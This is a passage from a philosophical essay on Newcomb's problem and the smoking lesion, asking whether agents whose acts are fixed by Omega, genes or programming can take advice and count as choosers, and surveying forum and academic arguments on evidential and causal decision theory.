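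The two pupils in each pair intend the same act, so exactly one of them does something she didn't intend. According to the commenter, a decision theory is meant to make you predictably act in ways that do well by some criterion, and it can't do this for people whose acts don't follow from their intentions.

Someone else in the discussion remarked that people often act against their intentions, as when they decide to work and then waste the afternoon. That is true, but a friend who calls after lunch will sometimes get a procrastinator back to her desk, so acting against one's intention is not enough to fail the advice test. In the commenter's version of the story, no call could get the EDT teacher's tails pupil to leave the second box.

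### Whether a programmed theory is enough

Heighn replied that Omega's creatures can count as agents, "at least if" Omega secured the coin's result by installing a decision theory that leads to it. Heighn saw no difference between doing this and building any other agent to follow a decision theory. Whether they are also rational depends on whether one considers followers of that theory rational. Heighn would probably not call followers of CDT rational, but guessed that many people would.

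On the installed-theory reading, this seems right. A tails agent with CDT installed responds to the same things as an ordinary follower of CDT, and if the ordinary follower is an agent when she takes both boxes, it is hard to see why the tails agent is not. Where a theory came from doesn't affect what its owner can respond to. But Heighn's "at least if" matters because an agent with a hard-coded rule may also have a decision theory, as all six orphans do, without that theory producing the act.

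Heighn still agrees with the commenter that the coin-flip case can't test a decision theory, because the coin settles which procedure the agent runs. So Heighn rejects step 4 of the argument and accepts step 5 for a different reason. Even if the chooser is an agent, the problem may be a bad way to compare decision theories.

One might object that the stranger's lie could not have moved the CDT agent to take one box, because Omega made sure that the tails agent would take both. But Omega can guarantee what an agent does without making it ignore everything it hears, because Omega predicts flawlessly and knows what the agent will hear. If Omega knows that no such stranger will turn up, it can build an agent that the stranger would have fooled, and the agent will still take both boxes.

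### Whether Omega could allow for the teacher

Treutlein relied on this kind of foresight when he answered the story of the gurus. He first argued that if the gurus could change the children's decision algorithms, the coin would no longer be linked to the act, and this would no longer be the decision problem he had posed. If they couldn't, each child must have some further way of deciding what to make of a guru's lessons, and Omega could have adjusted it so that the "wrong" theory never convinced the child.

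He pointed out that his readers were in the same position. He was trying to convince them of a decision theory, and what they already knew and believed would lead them to adopt or reject it. He joked that perhaps a reader who still wasn't convinced was living in the tails world, and Omega was tricking tails people into rejecting EDT by making them think about gurus.

If Omega does allow for the teachers, every pupil does what she decides to do. The CDT teacher's heads pupil now listens to years of lessons, decides that her teacher is wrong, and one-boxes on purpose. Each teacher still has one one-boxing pupil and one two-boxing pupil, so the totals in the table stay at $1,001,000 per pair. We therefore can't tell from the equal winnings whether the pupils were able to take advice.

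Whether Ann passes the advice test depends on how Omega arranged for the lessons to fail. Suppose Omega wants Ann to two-box and knows she will have the EDT teacher. It could make her a contrarian who rejects whatever her teacher recommends. With the CDT teacher, the same Ann would have one-boxed. She therefore passes the test, because her education changes what she does, even though Omega has arranged for the change to go in the direction the coin requires.

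Omega could also have made Ben so that every argument for one-boxing, from any teacher, seems flawed to him. Ben thinks about the problem and acts on his conclusion, so he isn't a hard-coded agent. No argument of the kind the gurus teach would change his choice, though a lie about a fee might. Whether Ben passes depends on whether "some advice" includes plain information or only arguments about how to decide. If only arguments count, he fails, and Treutlein's reply has replaced a child who can't act on her decision with one whom arguments can't persuade. Ben might still be an agent in the sense that Causey is, since Causey has heard the arguments against CDT and found none of them persuasive.

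Treutlein's description of children who don't find the wrong theory convincing fits Ben at least as well as Ann. But when he turns to Newcomb's problem, he describes someone more like Ann. He thinks that if Omega had made its prediction ten years ago and you had since visited one of the gurus, you would feel just as free as if it had made the prediction ten minutes ago. When you decided, you would find out that Omega had also taken the guru into account.

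The commenter who invented the gurus thought this depended on what Omega did ten years ago. If Omega predicts you accurately, it foresaw your lessons, and your decision now is still linked to the one it foresaw. If Omega only worked out what you would have done at the time in the traditional Newcomb's problem, the lessons may have changed you since, so the link is broken and you should take both boxes. If Omega worked out what your earlier self would have done in this version, including the ten-year delay, the commenter thought the link survived. You should then take one box, because you can't tell whether you are the person at the real boxes or the one in Omega's imagination.

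Omega's foresight matters even more when Omega has to guarantee an act as well as predict it. If a builder examined a child once and could not foresee her schooling, he could guarantee her act only by making her ignore what she was taught, at least on this subject. Only a builder who knows what she will be taught can leave her able to learn from it. The commenter who raised the advice objection assumed that Omega had made the agent ignore advice, but Treutlein gave Omega the powers it needs to leave the agent able to take it.

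### Advice that is pointless to give

Advising a coin-flip agent may seem absurd for another reason. Suppose you have looked into the opaque box and found it empty. You know that the coin landed tails and that Omega never fails, so you know that the agent will take both boxes. Arguing with her would be pointless, even if she is Ann, who has an open mind.

Elga's play contains a similar situation. Professor Evidentia, a follower of EDT who wants Neutra to suffer as few shocks as possible, is about to fire a stun gun at her. Last week, a device predicted whether Evidentia would shoot. If it predicted that she would, it did nothing, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it immediately gave Neutra twenty shocks. Evidentia doesn't know which of these happened. She reasons that if she shoots, Neutra will almost certainly have had one shock in total, and if she doesn't, twenty. Neutra remembers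 that she got no shocks last week, so she is already confident that Evidentia will shoot, but she argues with her anyway.

In a footnote, Elga explains why arguing can make sense even on evidential grounds. Suppose Evidentia is certain to shoot if Neutra says nothing, but there is a small chance r that Evidentia gives way if Neutra argues, even though Neutra had no shocks last week. The expected number of shocks is 1 if Neutra stays silent and 1 − r if Neutra argues. Arguing is better whenever r is above zero, which is possible because the device is excellent but not perfect. Omega is perfect, so r is zero for someone who has seen inside the box, and arguing with a coin-flip agent achieves nothing.

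But r would also be zero in the original Newcomb's problem if Omega were flawless and the adviser had looked into the box. If someone didn't count as an agent whenever advising them was pointless in this way, nobody facing a perfect predictor would be an agent. The advice test therefore has to concern what would happen if the chooser heard something different, not whether an adviser who already knows the outcome should speak.

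As a last resort, Neutra tries to tell Evidentia what happened last week. Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears and shouts over her, explaining that she would see no point in shooting if she knew what had happened, whatever it was. The device would then have predicted that she would hold back, and Neutra would have received the twenty shocks. With her ears blocked, Evidentia is as hard to reach as an agent with a hard-coded rule, but she blocked them because she knows that the news would change what she did. It would be odd to say that she is not an agent at that moment, so the test should cover advice that a chooser could take in if she let herself hear it.

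### "But I don't have a choice"

Treutlein had anticipated a simpler complaint. He said many people who hear the story object that if someone else created their source code, they never had a choice to begin with. He answered that "that's the exact situation in which we all find ourselves at all times!" Physics determines how our minds work and what we choose, much as a programmer determines what an AI does, and it predetermined every word of his post too. He added that the chooser's act is no less determined in his problem than in Newcomb's, and that knowing this doesn't help anyone decide. We can assume we have a choice until we make it, and then we find out what we were always going to do.

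This is a good answer to people who object that the agent's act has a cause outside the agent. It doesn't answer the commenter on Heighn's reply, who had already granted that deterministic things can be agents. Physics determines what you do partly through what you read and hear. Your act may be determined through a conversation with your teacher, in which case a different conversation would have led to a different act. On the hard-coded reading, the conversation has no effect on what you do.

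*Did EDT get it right all along?* quotes AlephNeil on updateless decision theory and the smoking lesion. AlephNeil wrote that if the lesion makes people smoke without changing what they want, their source code must in some sense be "partially written" before they can exercise any control over it. Genes and upbringing partially write everyone's code in this sense, and Treutlein is right that this leaves room for choice. But a hard-coded rule about Omega's boxes leaves the agent nothing to decide about them.

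Philosophers who work on deliberation give some support to Treutlein's remark that knowing you are determined won't help you decide. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that the dispute between Levi and Joyce about predicting one's own choice is largely about words, because Joyce classes some states as beliefs that others would call intentions. They find that both sides can accept Joyce's principle that someone who is still deliberating may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do.

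Liu and Price explain the principle by comparing it with a question about the weather. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you consider whether it is raining rather than examining your mind. Similarly, if a person is deliberating and someone asks what she is going to do, she normally answers by making up her mind. An agent with a hard-coded rule can't answer this way, because even if she makes up her mind to take one box, she can't infer from that which boxes she will take. To find out, she would need evidence about the coin, and she would be foolish to ignore it.

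The difference would show up in how she bets. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher whose work in the 1920s founded this way of thinking about probability, measured a person's degree of belief by the bets she would accept. Liu and Price point out that the method breaks down for bets on an act she is now choosing, because the bet just adds a prize to one of her options. Suppose that someone gives a coin-flip agent a ticket that pays $2,000 if she takes only one box. If she has CDT installed, two-boxing was $1,000 better and the ticket makes one-boxing $1,000 better, so she one-boxes. The ticket has worked as a bribe, and it tells us nothing about how likely she thought she was to one-box. (Omega must therefore have foreseen that a tails agent of this kind would never get such a ticket.)

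If she has a hard-coded rule and knows it, the ticket can't affect which boxes she takes. It is worth 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,000 to her, the same as a ticket that pays $2,000 if a fair coin lands heads, and she should be willing to sell it for anything more than that. She is betting on her own act as she would bet on a stranger's. So Treutlein's advice to assume that you have a choice until you make it suits an agent with an installed theory, but it would mislead someone who knew that a hard-coded rule would determine what she does.

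### Being deaf about one choice

Even the agent with the hard-coded rule may be open to advice about everything else. Someone with this one rule added to an otherwise human brain could hold a job, change her mind about politics and take a friend's advice about where to live. The rule would affect her only when Omega offered her the boxes. The commenter's phrase "in respect of this particular action" allows for this, and is a sensible way to talk about agency. But it doesn't follow that Omega's creations are "certainly not rational agents", unless the commenter means only in this choice.

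She could even take advice about the boxes, as long as it was not about which of them to take. Suppose that before she takes any, an investor offers her $600,000 for whatever she is about to win. Decision theory applies to this offer in the ordinary way. Her expected winnings are $500,500, so she should accept if she cares only about money. A teacher who had taught her to calculate expected values would have made her $99,500 better off on average, but could not have changed which boxes she takes.

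We therefore need to say which choice we mean. "What should she do about Omega's offer?" might include whether to sell her winnings, a choice for which she is an agent, while "Which boxes should she take?" covers only the boxes. A person who follows a narrow rule about the boxes but is otherwise open to reason fails the advice test only for that choice, whereas a program that prints "two-box" and does nothing else would fail it for every choice.

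### Whether an evaluation needs a listener

The remaining way to resist the argument is to reject premise 1 and hold that we can judge an act, such as the gambler's bad bet, even if nobody could have talked the person out of it.

*Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, an essay about ideals of rationality, defends a view of this kind with the example of a maze. Every maze that you can get through has a shortest path, even if nobody inside can tell which it is or would be wise to look for it. A walker with a poor memory may do best to keep her left hand on the wall and follow it to the exit. If the maze's owner truthfully told her that a right turn was on the shortest path, she might still be wiser to turn left, because leaving her wall even once could send her in circles. Whether a path is short is a separate question from whether a method of walking tends to find short paths, so one can study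 the first question without recommending anything to a walker.

If expected payoff is like distance, we can rank one-boxing and two-boxing without supposing that a coin-flip agent could use the ranking. This weakens premise 1 and explains why, after the tails pupil has gone home with her $1,000, people can still argue about what she ought to have done. Treutlein presents his case in a similar way. He asks the reader to imagine standing in front of the boxes, and the reader can follow an argument even if the agent can't.

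But the comparison with a maze has limits. A maze has several paths, one of which is the shortest. If the walker is a toy train on a fixed track, that path still exists, but it would be strange to criticise the train for not taking it. Criticising an agent for taking both boxes likewise assumes that she could have taken only one, which is doubtful if she has a hard-coded rule to take both.

People also agree about how to measure the length of a path, but followers of CDT and EDT disagree about how to measure the value of an act. One of Treutlein's critics complained that if he could declare one-boxing correct and judge theories by whether they recommended it, someone else could declare two-boxing correct and reject EDT the same way. The critic wanted him to show instead that following EDT benefits people in situations without Omega. When people can take a theory's advice, both sides can see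 what happens to those who take it, even if they disagree about what the results mean, as they do in Newcomb's problem. When agents have hard-coded rules, neither side can do this, because all three teachers' pupils go home with the same amount.

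## Genes that incline and genes that compel

The coin-flip agent is hypothetical, but genes do influence what people want and do. Decision theorists used genes in test cases before Treutlein, who adapted his coin-flip story from one such case. In these cases, too, it matters how the act comes about. A gene might make someone smoke by making her want to, or it might make her smoke regardless of what she wants.

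### The smoking lesion and the two-boxing gene

In the smoking lesion problem, smokers get lung cancer more often than other people only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. You would enjoy smoking whether or not you get cancer, but you care far more about avoiding cancer. Should you smoke? *Smoking Lesion*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the problem "needlessly confusing", and readers do have to ignore the fact that real cigarettes cause cancer.

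CDT recommends smoking, and EDT apparently recommends refraining. Most people who discuss the case think refraining is a mistake, but a few accept EDT's recommendation. One reader of *The Smoking Lesion*, an online article about the problem, thought that if every smoker so far had turned out to have the lesion, you should obviously not smoke.

*Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* (Oesterheld, 2015) replaces the cigarettes in the lesion problem with Newcomb's boxes. In this version, a study has found that most people who two-box have a certain gene and that one-boxers lack it. Omega reads your DNA instead of simulating you, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you don't have the gene. The extra $1,000 corresponds to the pleasure of smoking, the gene to the lesion and the empty box to the cancer, so the two problems seem to have the same structure. Yet Oesterheld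 presumes that most of his readers would one-box here, although many of them would smoke in the lesion problem.

He suspected that people tacitly assume the lesion in the medical version produces a feeling they could notice and then discount. In his own story, you know only that the gene usually leads to two-boxing, not how it works. He suggested in the comments that the gene might make you certain that you don't have it, or comfortable with decision theories whose names start with "C".

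A gene could therefore influence what you do in at least three ways. It could change your desires, for example by giving you a craving. It could change your reasoning, for example by making the case for CDT seem stronger to you. Or it could act on your movements, so that your hand closes on both boxes after you have decided to take one. The boundary between desires and reasoning is not sharp. When Yudkowsky and Soares formalise the smoking lesion, they assume that the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and they represent this by having her run one of two decision procedures. But a gene that acts only on movements leaves both desires and reasoning unchanged.

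### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT deny that it recommends against smoking. They argue, as Treutlein noted, that anyone who notices the urge to smoke already has the evidence of the lesion that smoking would provide. This argument is called the tickle defence, after that urge.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 500 carry the gene. Eighty percent of the carriers feel an urge to smoke, compared with 20% of the others. The smoking rate is 75% among people with the urge and 25% among people without it.

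| | Carriers who smoke | Carriers who don't | Non-carriers who smoke | Non-carriers who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge | 300 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| No urge | 25 | 75 | 100 | 300 |

Of the 500 smokers, 325 (65%) carry the gene, as do 175 (35%) of the 500 non-smokers. Suppose for simplicity that every carrier gets cancer and nobody else does, and that cancer has a value of −100 and smoking a value of 1. A follower of EDT who knows nothing about her urges values smoking at 1 − 65 = −64 and refraining at −35, so she refrains.

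Suppose she notices that she has the urge. Of the 375 smokers with the urge, 300 are carriers, which is 80%. Of the 125 non-smokers with the urge, 100 are carriers, which is also 80%. Smoking is now worth 1 − 80 = −79 to her and refraining −80, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. The same holds if she notices that she has no urge, because the figure is then 20% whether she smokes or not. Once she knows whether she has the urge, her act is no further evidence about the gene.

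Newcomb's problem doesn't include an urge, so Ellery Eells proposed a substitute called a metatickle, which is a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes the underlying assumption that whatever causes a rational person to act does so by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best to her. If she believes this and knows what she believes and wants, she already has all the evidence her act could give her. Richard Jeffrey's version relies on the agent's beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), both versions depend on the agent's ability to anticipate her own choice. If either works, a follower of EDT takes both boxes.

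But she may not be able to reach this conclusion by deliberating. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent gradually becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better. Let d be the probability that the box is full if she one-boxes, minus the probability that it is full if she two-boxes. According to EDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × d − $1,000 more than two-boxing, so it looks better whenever d is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that d shrinks towards zero as she becomes certain of either act. If she starts out undecided, she becomes more confident that she will one-box until d falls to 0.001. The acts then look equally good, so her confidence stops changing, and she remains almost sure that she will one-box.

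Huttegger replies that a tie between the acts is no reason to stop thinking. If she keeps learning about her own attitudes, d keeps falling, two-boxing becomes the preferred act, and she becomes certain that she will take both boxes. This requires her beliefs and desires to capture enough of what connects her act with the contents of the box for d to fall below 0.001, though they need not capture all of it.

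### Desires the agent cannot see

The tickle defence assumes that the gene works by causing a desire and that the agent knows what she desires. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a 2021 blog post about Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, mainly questions the second assumption. Decision theories require an agent to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she might do this reliably without being able to say what they are.

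Ahmed suggests that she would discover her desire by deliberating, since deciding to smoke would make her confident that she will smoke. The post replies that this information comes too late, because smoking would still be bad news while she is only fairly confident, and by the time she is certain, she has already made up her mind. David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, granted that a fully rational agent who knew her own mind could not face a Newcomb problem. But he thought we could still ask what a partly rational agent should do if she can't quite tell how strong her desires are.

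It is also unclear how the correlation could arise among people who all follow one theory. If EDT tells everyone not to smoke and everyone obeys, carriers smoke no more often than anyone else, so smoking isn't a sign of the lesion. Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, calls the classic problem ill-posed for this reason. A commenter replying in *tobytrem's Shortform* made a similar complaint about CDT. Its followers always smoke in this problem, so if the population statistics come from people who decide in other ways, a follower of CDT would be wrong to apply them to herself.

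The correlation can still arise if the gene changes what people want. In a version from the 2021 post, carriers want to smoke so strongly that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Carriers who follow EDT therefore smoke. You aren't a carrier, but you don't know this, and you can't tell how strong your desire is. Refraining would be excellent news for you, so according to EDT you should refrain, even though smoking wouldn't harm you. The post presents this as bad advice but expresses some doubt about whether the story is coherent.

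Demski's own repair uses robots. Half of them gain 10 units of value from smoking, the other half lose 1, and all of them lose 100 if destroyed. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that gains from smoking, whether or not it smokes. One part of each robot holds its beliefs, and another part uses those beliefs and the robot's utility function to calculate each act's value. The part that holds the beliefs has no access to the utility function or the calculation, so a robot can learn what it likes only from what it does. Each robot also smokes at random on rare occasions.

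Suppose the robots follow EDT. If smoke-lovers smoked freely and the others hardly ever did, smoking would be a nearly certain sign of destruction, so smoke-lovers would stop. They would start if both kinds smoked equally rarely, because smoking would then be no evidence of destruction. According to a formula that one commenter derived, they settle at smoking one and a half times as often as the others, which is still very rarely. About 60% of the robots that smoke are then smoke-lovers, compared with about 50% of those that don't. A smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50 and refraining at −50, so it has no reason to change. Smoke-lovers that follow CDT simply smoke, and since the hunter destroys them either way, they finish with −90 instead of −100.

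Another commenter argued that the problem arises because a smoke-lover counts smoking as worth 10 even when it considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover. The problem would disappear, on this view, if it used the other kind of robot's values for that possibility. The commenter also found payoffs that make CDT do worse. Suppose that robots don't mind destruction, and that smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that he won't. A smoke-lover that follows CDT and thinks it has an even chance of being a smoke-lover values smoking at −40, so it refrains and gets nothing. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so it smokes and gets 10.

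These robots are badly designed, as Demski admits, but they seem to choose. If you told one of his EDT smoke-lovers that its number was on the hunter's list, it would smoke, because it would have nothing left to lose. The robot's hidden desire affects its actions through a calculation that also depends on its beliefs. So a chooser can pass the advice test without knowing what it wants, and the failure of the tickle defence here is no reason to deny that it is an agent.

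### Causes that bypass reasoning

The case is different if the gene can cause smoking without acting through the agent's reasoning. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Suppose that, as before, 75% of carriers and 75% of non-carriers among the 500 people with the urge decide to smoke, and do so. But now half of the carriers who decide against smoking find themselves lighting a cigarette anyway.

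That adds 50 smokers, all of them carriers. Among people with the urge, there are now 425 smokers, of whom 350 (82%) are carriers, and 75 non-smokers, of whom 50 (67%) are. Smoking is therefore further evidence of the gene, even for someone who knows they have the urge. Smoking is worth about −81 and refraining about −67, so EDT again seems to recommend refraining.

Ahmed answers that someone in this position can choose only what to try to do, not whether she smokes. Among people with the urge, 80% of those who decide to smoke are carriers, and so are 80% of those who decide not to. Her decision is therefore no evidence about whether she has the gene, so EDT recommends trying to smoke. The 2021 post says this is right.

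Ahmed's answer saves EDT by removing one of the agent's options. She can no longer simply choose not to smoke, although deciding not to still makes it more likely that she won't. A coin-flip agent with a hard-coded rule lacks even this influence. She can try to take one box or both, but she gets the same money either way, so the two attempts are equally good according to both EDT and CDT. That supports the view that she has no decision to make about the boxes.

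A hidden cause could also influence the decision itself. Huttegger considers agents who know their own beliefs and desires but think something else affects what they choose. He says someone acts with "integrity" if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she regards as correct. If she doubts that she has integrity, her act may still be evidence about the box after she has finished thinking, and EDT may still recommend one-boxing. Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only for someone who doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent. Such a person may take the right boxes if she follows CDT, but she still believes that her reasons didn't fully determine what she did.

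Demski's robots suggest that this conclusion is too strong. Their choices do come from their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule, but EDT and CDT disagree about what they should do. Huttegger avoids such cases by assuming that agents can introspect. His point is more convincing about causes that aren't beliefs or desires, but even these may impair an agent only slightly. If a gene tipped one close decision in a hundred, for example, the agent would still make the other ninety-nine by reasoning.

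### "I am not making the decision at all"

Some commenters on Oesterheld's post discussed a gene that completely determines the act. One wrote that if a gene determines the decision, "I am not making the decision at all." The commenter argued that any real attempt to decide would depend on understanding logic, knowing common mistakes and having experience with the arguments about Newcomb's problem. None of these would matter if the choice had been settled since birth. Either the gene would override the commenter's reasoning in this one case, or that reasoning would have been hopelessly flawed from the start.

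Another commenter replied that this was like saying you don't make a decision if your brain determines it. The answer was "Not quite", because the original comment had listed what has to happen for someone to make a decision. The critic responded that the gene presumably works together with those things.

Brains reach decisions by following arguments and remembering past mistakes. The comparison with the brain succeeds if the gene helps to build a brain that finds one argument especially convincing, because a person with that gene would still be deciding, though perhaps badly. But it fails if the gene would produce two-boxing whatever the person understood or remembered, because brains don't normally work like that. Neither commenter could tell from the story which kind of gene it was, since Oesterheld didn't specify how it works.

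Other people in the discussion worried that advice would be pointless. One wrote that it is useless to tell someone what she should do if she will follow her genes in all circumstances. When another concluded that deliberating was pointless too, a commenter compared this to telling a deterministic chess computer not to look ahead because it can't affect its moves, which would make it play badly. The comparison works for genes that act through deliberation, because looking ahead is part of how the computer chooses its move, but not for a gene that acts like a reflex. Another commenter imagined that Omega pays $1,000,000 to people with a gene that makes them sneeze in bright light, and separately pays $1,000 to anyone who doesn't sneeze when it shines a light at them. You should hold the sneeze in if you can, but the commenter saw no reason to ask what you should do if the gene simply makes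 you sneeze.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie had a similar doubt about Newcomb's problem. Neal reports that Mackie thought it "idle" to ask what a person should do if her earlier character determines her choice, though Mackie qualified this for cases where character doesn't rigidly determine the choice. But unlike the sneezing gene, a person's character usually affects her choices by affecting what she finds convincing.

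In a comment on Oesterheld's post, Wei Dai distinguished between genes that create "compulsions overriding deliberate decision making" and genes for a way of deciding. If followers of updateless theory one-box in Oesterheld's problem, two-boxing correlates only with genes that create compulsions or that give people ways of deciding unrelated to updateless theory. If followers of updateless theory two-box, two-boxing also correlates with genes for following the theory.

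Dai thought that the right choice therefore depends on how Omega picks the gene. If Omega picks a human gene at random, and it merely happens to correlate with two-boxing, updateless reasoners would not fill any more boxes by one-boxing, so they should two-box and take the extra $1,000. If Omega instead looks for the most common gene that correlates with two-boxing, it might pick theirs if they two-box, and their opaque boxes would then be empty, so they would do better to one-box. Oesterheld replied that Omega does look for the two-boxing gene in his story, and wondered whether the random version was a Newcomb problem at all.

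Dai's distinction also shows how little we can learn about agency from the study in Oesterheld's story. The two-boxers in the study could include both people whose compulsion no argument would have stopped and people who reasoned their way to taking both boxes. The correlation between gene and act could be equally strong in both groups.

### The forced two-boxer

Sometimes the interference is obvious. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, an online post, describes Susan, whose gene correlates with both her liking for smoking and her decision to smoke. The post's author thought that one-boxers should advise her not to smoke, because in both her problem and Newcomb's, an earlier state of the person causes the choice and the payoff separately. In response, a commenter imagined that Omega examines a committed one-boxer and fills the boxes, but then someone called Mentok takes control of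 the one-boxer and forces him to take both. The commenter asked whether the opaque box contains the million.

The author answered that the box is full if Omega could not have foreseen Mentok. If Omega did foresee him, the box is empty, but then the earlier state that matters includes Mentok as well as the one-boxer. The commenter objected that a perfect predictor would not have missed Mentok, so the first case contradicts itself.

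The victim leaves with $1,001,000 if Omega failed to account for Mentok and $1,000 if it did. It would be odd to praise him for the larger sum or blame him for the smaller one, since he didn't decide to take both boxes in either case. Omega can predict his movements perfectly by taking Mentok into account, but that doesn't make them his choice.

*Alien implant* is a variant of the smoking lesion in which it is harder to say what counts as part of the person. People have a device in their brains with a dial that stays in one of two positions. Everyone whose dial is in the first position smokes and dies of cancer, and everyone else does neither. Scientists can't tell whether the device detects people's choices or causes them. One commenter complained that a device that caused them "takes all autonomy away from the human". The story's author replied that the device might do both, and that one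 could count it as part of the person, so that the two together would have as much autonomy as anybody.

This is plausible if the device helps the person weigh reasons, as ordinary brain tissue does. If it makes her hand reach for a cigarette after she has decided to quit, it is more like Mentok, and its location inside her skull seems irrelevant.

The critic also asked what would happen if people learned that all smokers die. Either nobody could persuade the people with the first setting to stop, so trying would be pointless, or the device would be fallible, and those who stopped would die anyway. The author answered that you could still persuade an individual, and would then discover that her dial had been in the second position all along. If you persuaded someone against her dial, you would be like a "Super-Omega" who reverses people's decisions after Omega has left, and she would still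 get cancer. But she would have stopped because of something you told her, unlike the one-boxer whom Mentok controlled.

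## Choosers whose decision has been predicted

Mentok overrules a decision that the one-boxer has already made. In the original Newcomb's problem, Omega predicts what the chooser will do and fills the opaque box to match, without interfering with her choice. But if Omega never makes mistakes, she will certainly do what it predicted, so she may seem as fixed as a coin-flip agent.

### Programs that Omega can read

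In the comments on *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a reader called Unknowns argued that determinism makes no difference to what one should do. Unknowns imagined playing Omega against a group of AI programs. The programs are deterministic, receive no input except an understanding of the game, and may not look at their own source code. Omega reads each program's code, puts the million in the opaque box if the program will one-box, and leaves the box empty otherwise. Unknowns thought one-boxing was clearly the only good decision for these programs, and added that if being deterministic were enough to stop a program from making a choice, no AI would ever work in the real world.

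Unknowns also described a program that uses its own programming as an excuse to take both boxes. It reasons that it is lucky if Omega likes programs of its kind, and that if Omega doesn't, acting like a one-boxer won't help. But Omega had already read the code, seen that the program would reason this way, and left the opaque box empty.

Like coin-flip agents, these programs have only one possible output, but Omega treats them differently. In Treutlein's problem, Omega flips the coin and then builds an agent whose act will match it. The programs in Unknowns's game already exist, and Omega matches the money to each one. A program whose reasoning led it to one-box would have faced a full box, whereas a coin-flip agent's reasoning has no effect on how the coin fell.

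Another commenter thought the right choice depended on which part of the code Omega read. Suppose that every AI contains a variable named TMP3, which is true in most one-boxers and false in most two-boxers, and that Omega looks only at this variable. The commenter would take both boxes, since doing so wouldn't change TMP3. But if Omega worked out the choice from the whole program, the commenter would one-box, because "My programming isn't responsible for my reasoning, it is my reasoning."

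Unknowns saw no difference between the two cases. This disagreement matters more for which act is best than for whether the chooser is an agent, because the same program could play against both versions of Omega.

### Predicting the adviser as well

Unknowns's programs can't take advice, because they receive nothing but the rules of the game. It is easy to change this. The following program reads a message from an adviser and looks for any mention of a fee for taking the transparent box:

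```
message = input()
fee = fee_mentioned(message)   # 0 if there is no mention of a fee
reply = "two-box" if fee < 1000 else "one-box"
print(reply)
```

Suppose the adviser is a deterministic program too. On weekdays it outputs a false message that there is a $2,000 fee, and at weekends it outputs only "good morning". Omega reads both programs and checks the calendar.

| Day | Message | Program prints | Omega predicted | Winnings |
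|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | "There is a $2,000 fee" | "one-box" | "one-box" | $1,000,000 |
| Saturday | "Good morning" | "two-box" | "two-box" | $1,000 |

Omega is right on both days, although the message changes what the program does.

To predict a chooser who listens to advice, Omega also has to know what she will hear, which may mean studying her adviser, the people who taught the adviser, and so on. But Omega doesn't have to make her ignore the advice. So an ordinary Newcomb chooser can still pass the advice test, even if physics settles her choice in advance, as Treutlein says.

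### Announcing the prediction

Omega can't always predict a message in this way. If the adviser has looked inside the opaque box, her message may depend on Omega's prediction, which itself depends on her message. Unknowns raised an extreme case of this, asking whether you could take both boxes after Omega puts the million in the opaque box and tells you that it is completely certain you will take only one.

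The commenter who invented TMP3 answered that this would never happen to them. They said that Omega could perhaps predict some people with certainty even after telling them the prediction, but not the commenter. Unknowns agreed that you often can't predict what someone will do if you are going to tell them the prediction.

Philosophers have discussed such cases since the 1960s under the name "the paradox of predictability". Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that in some situations nobody could predict what a person would do. Lewis and Richardson (2009), in *Scriven on human unpredictability*, a reply first published in 1966, say he meant this to cover "a suitable robot" as well. The argument did not depend on randomness in physics or on gaps in the predictor's knowledge.

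Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a very simple machine that produces the puzzle. It has a red light and a green light, and when someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will turn on, it turns on the other one. Even a predictor who knew all the laws of nature, the complete state of the universe at some past moment and how the machine worked could not feed it a correct prediction.

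Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the problem as an equation. Let P be the prediction that the chooser hears and f(P) what she does after hearing it. The prediction is correct only if P = f(P). If there are two possible predictions and two possible acts, there are four ways in which a deterministic chooser could respond:

| Chooser | Told "you will one-box" | Told "you will two-box" | True announcements |
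|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxes | "You will one-box" |
| Always two-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | "You will two-box" |
| Does what she hears | One-boxes | Two-boxes | Either |
| Does the opposite | Two-boxes | One-boxes | Neither |

Rummens and Cuypers call a chooser "fatalist" if she does what she is told she will do and "contrapredictive" if she does the opposite. An input-insensitive chooser does the same thing whatever Omega tells her, so exactly one of the predictions it could give her is true. Omega cannot give a contrapredictive chooser a true prediction of what she will do.

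The test only works if the chooser has time to respond. Several philosophers suggested that a predictor could beat a contrapredictive chooser by calculating faster than she does. Rummens and Cuypers reply that if she could react arbitrarily quickly, the predictor would have to wait until the last instant before her act, which would hardly count as predicting it. They therefore require the predictor to commit to a prediction at a fixed time before the act.

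### Why Omega needs an opaque box

A contrapredictive chooser can still be deterministic. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor has a default answer that it gives whenever it can't find a correct one. If its default for Dorst's device is "red", anyone who knows this can work out that the device will turn on its green light. The predictor can work this out too, but if it announced "green", the device would turn on the red light.

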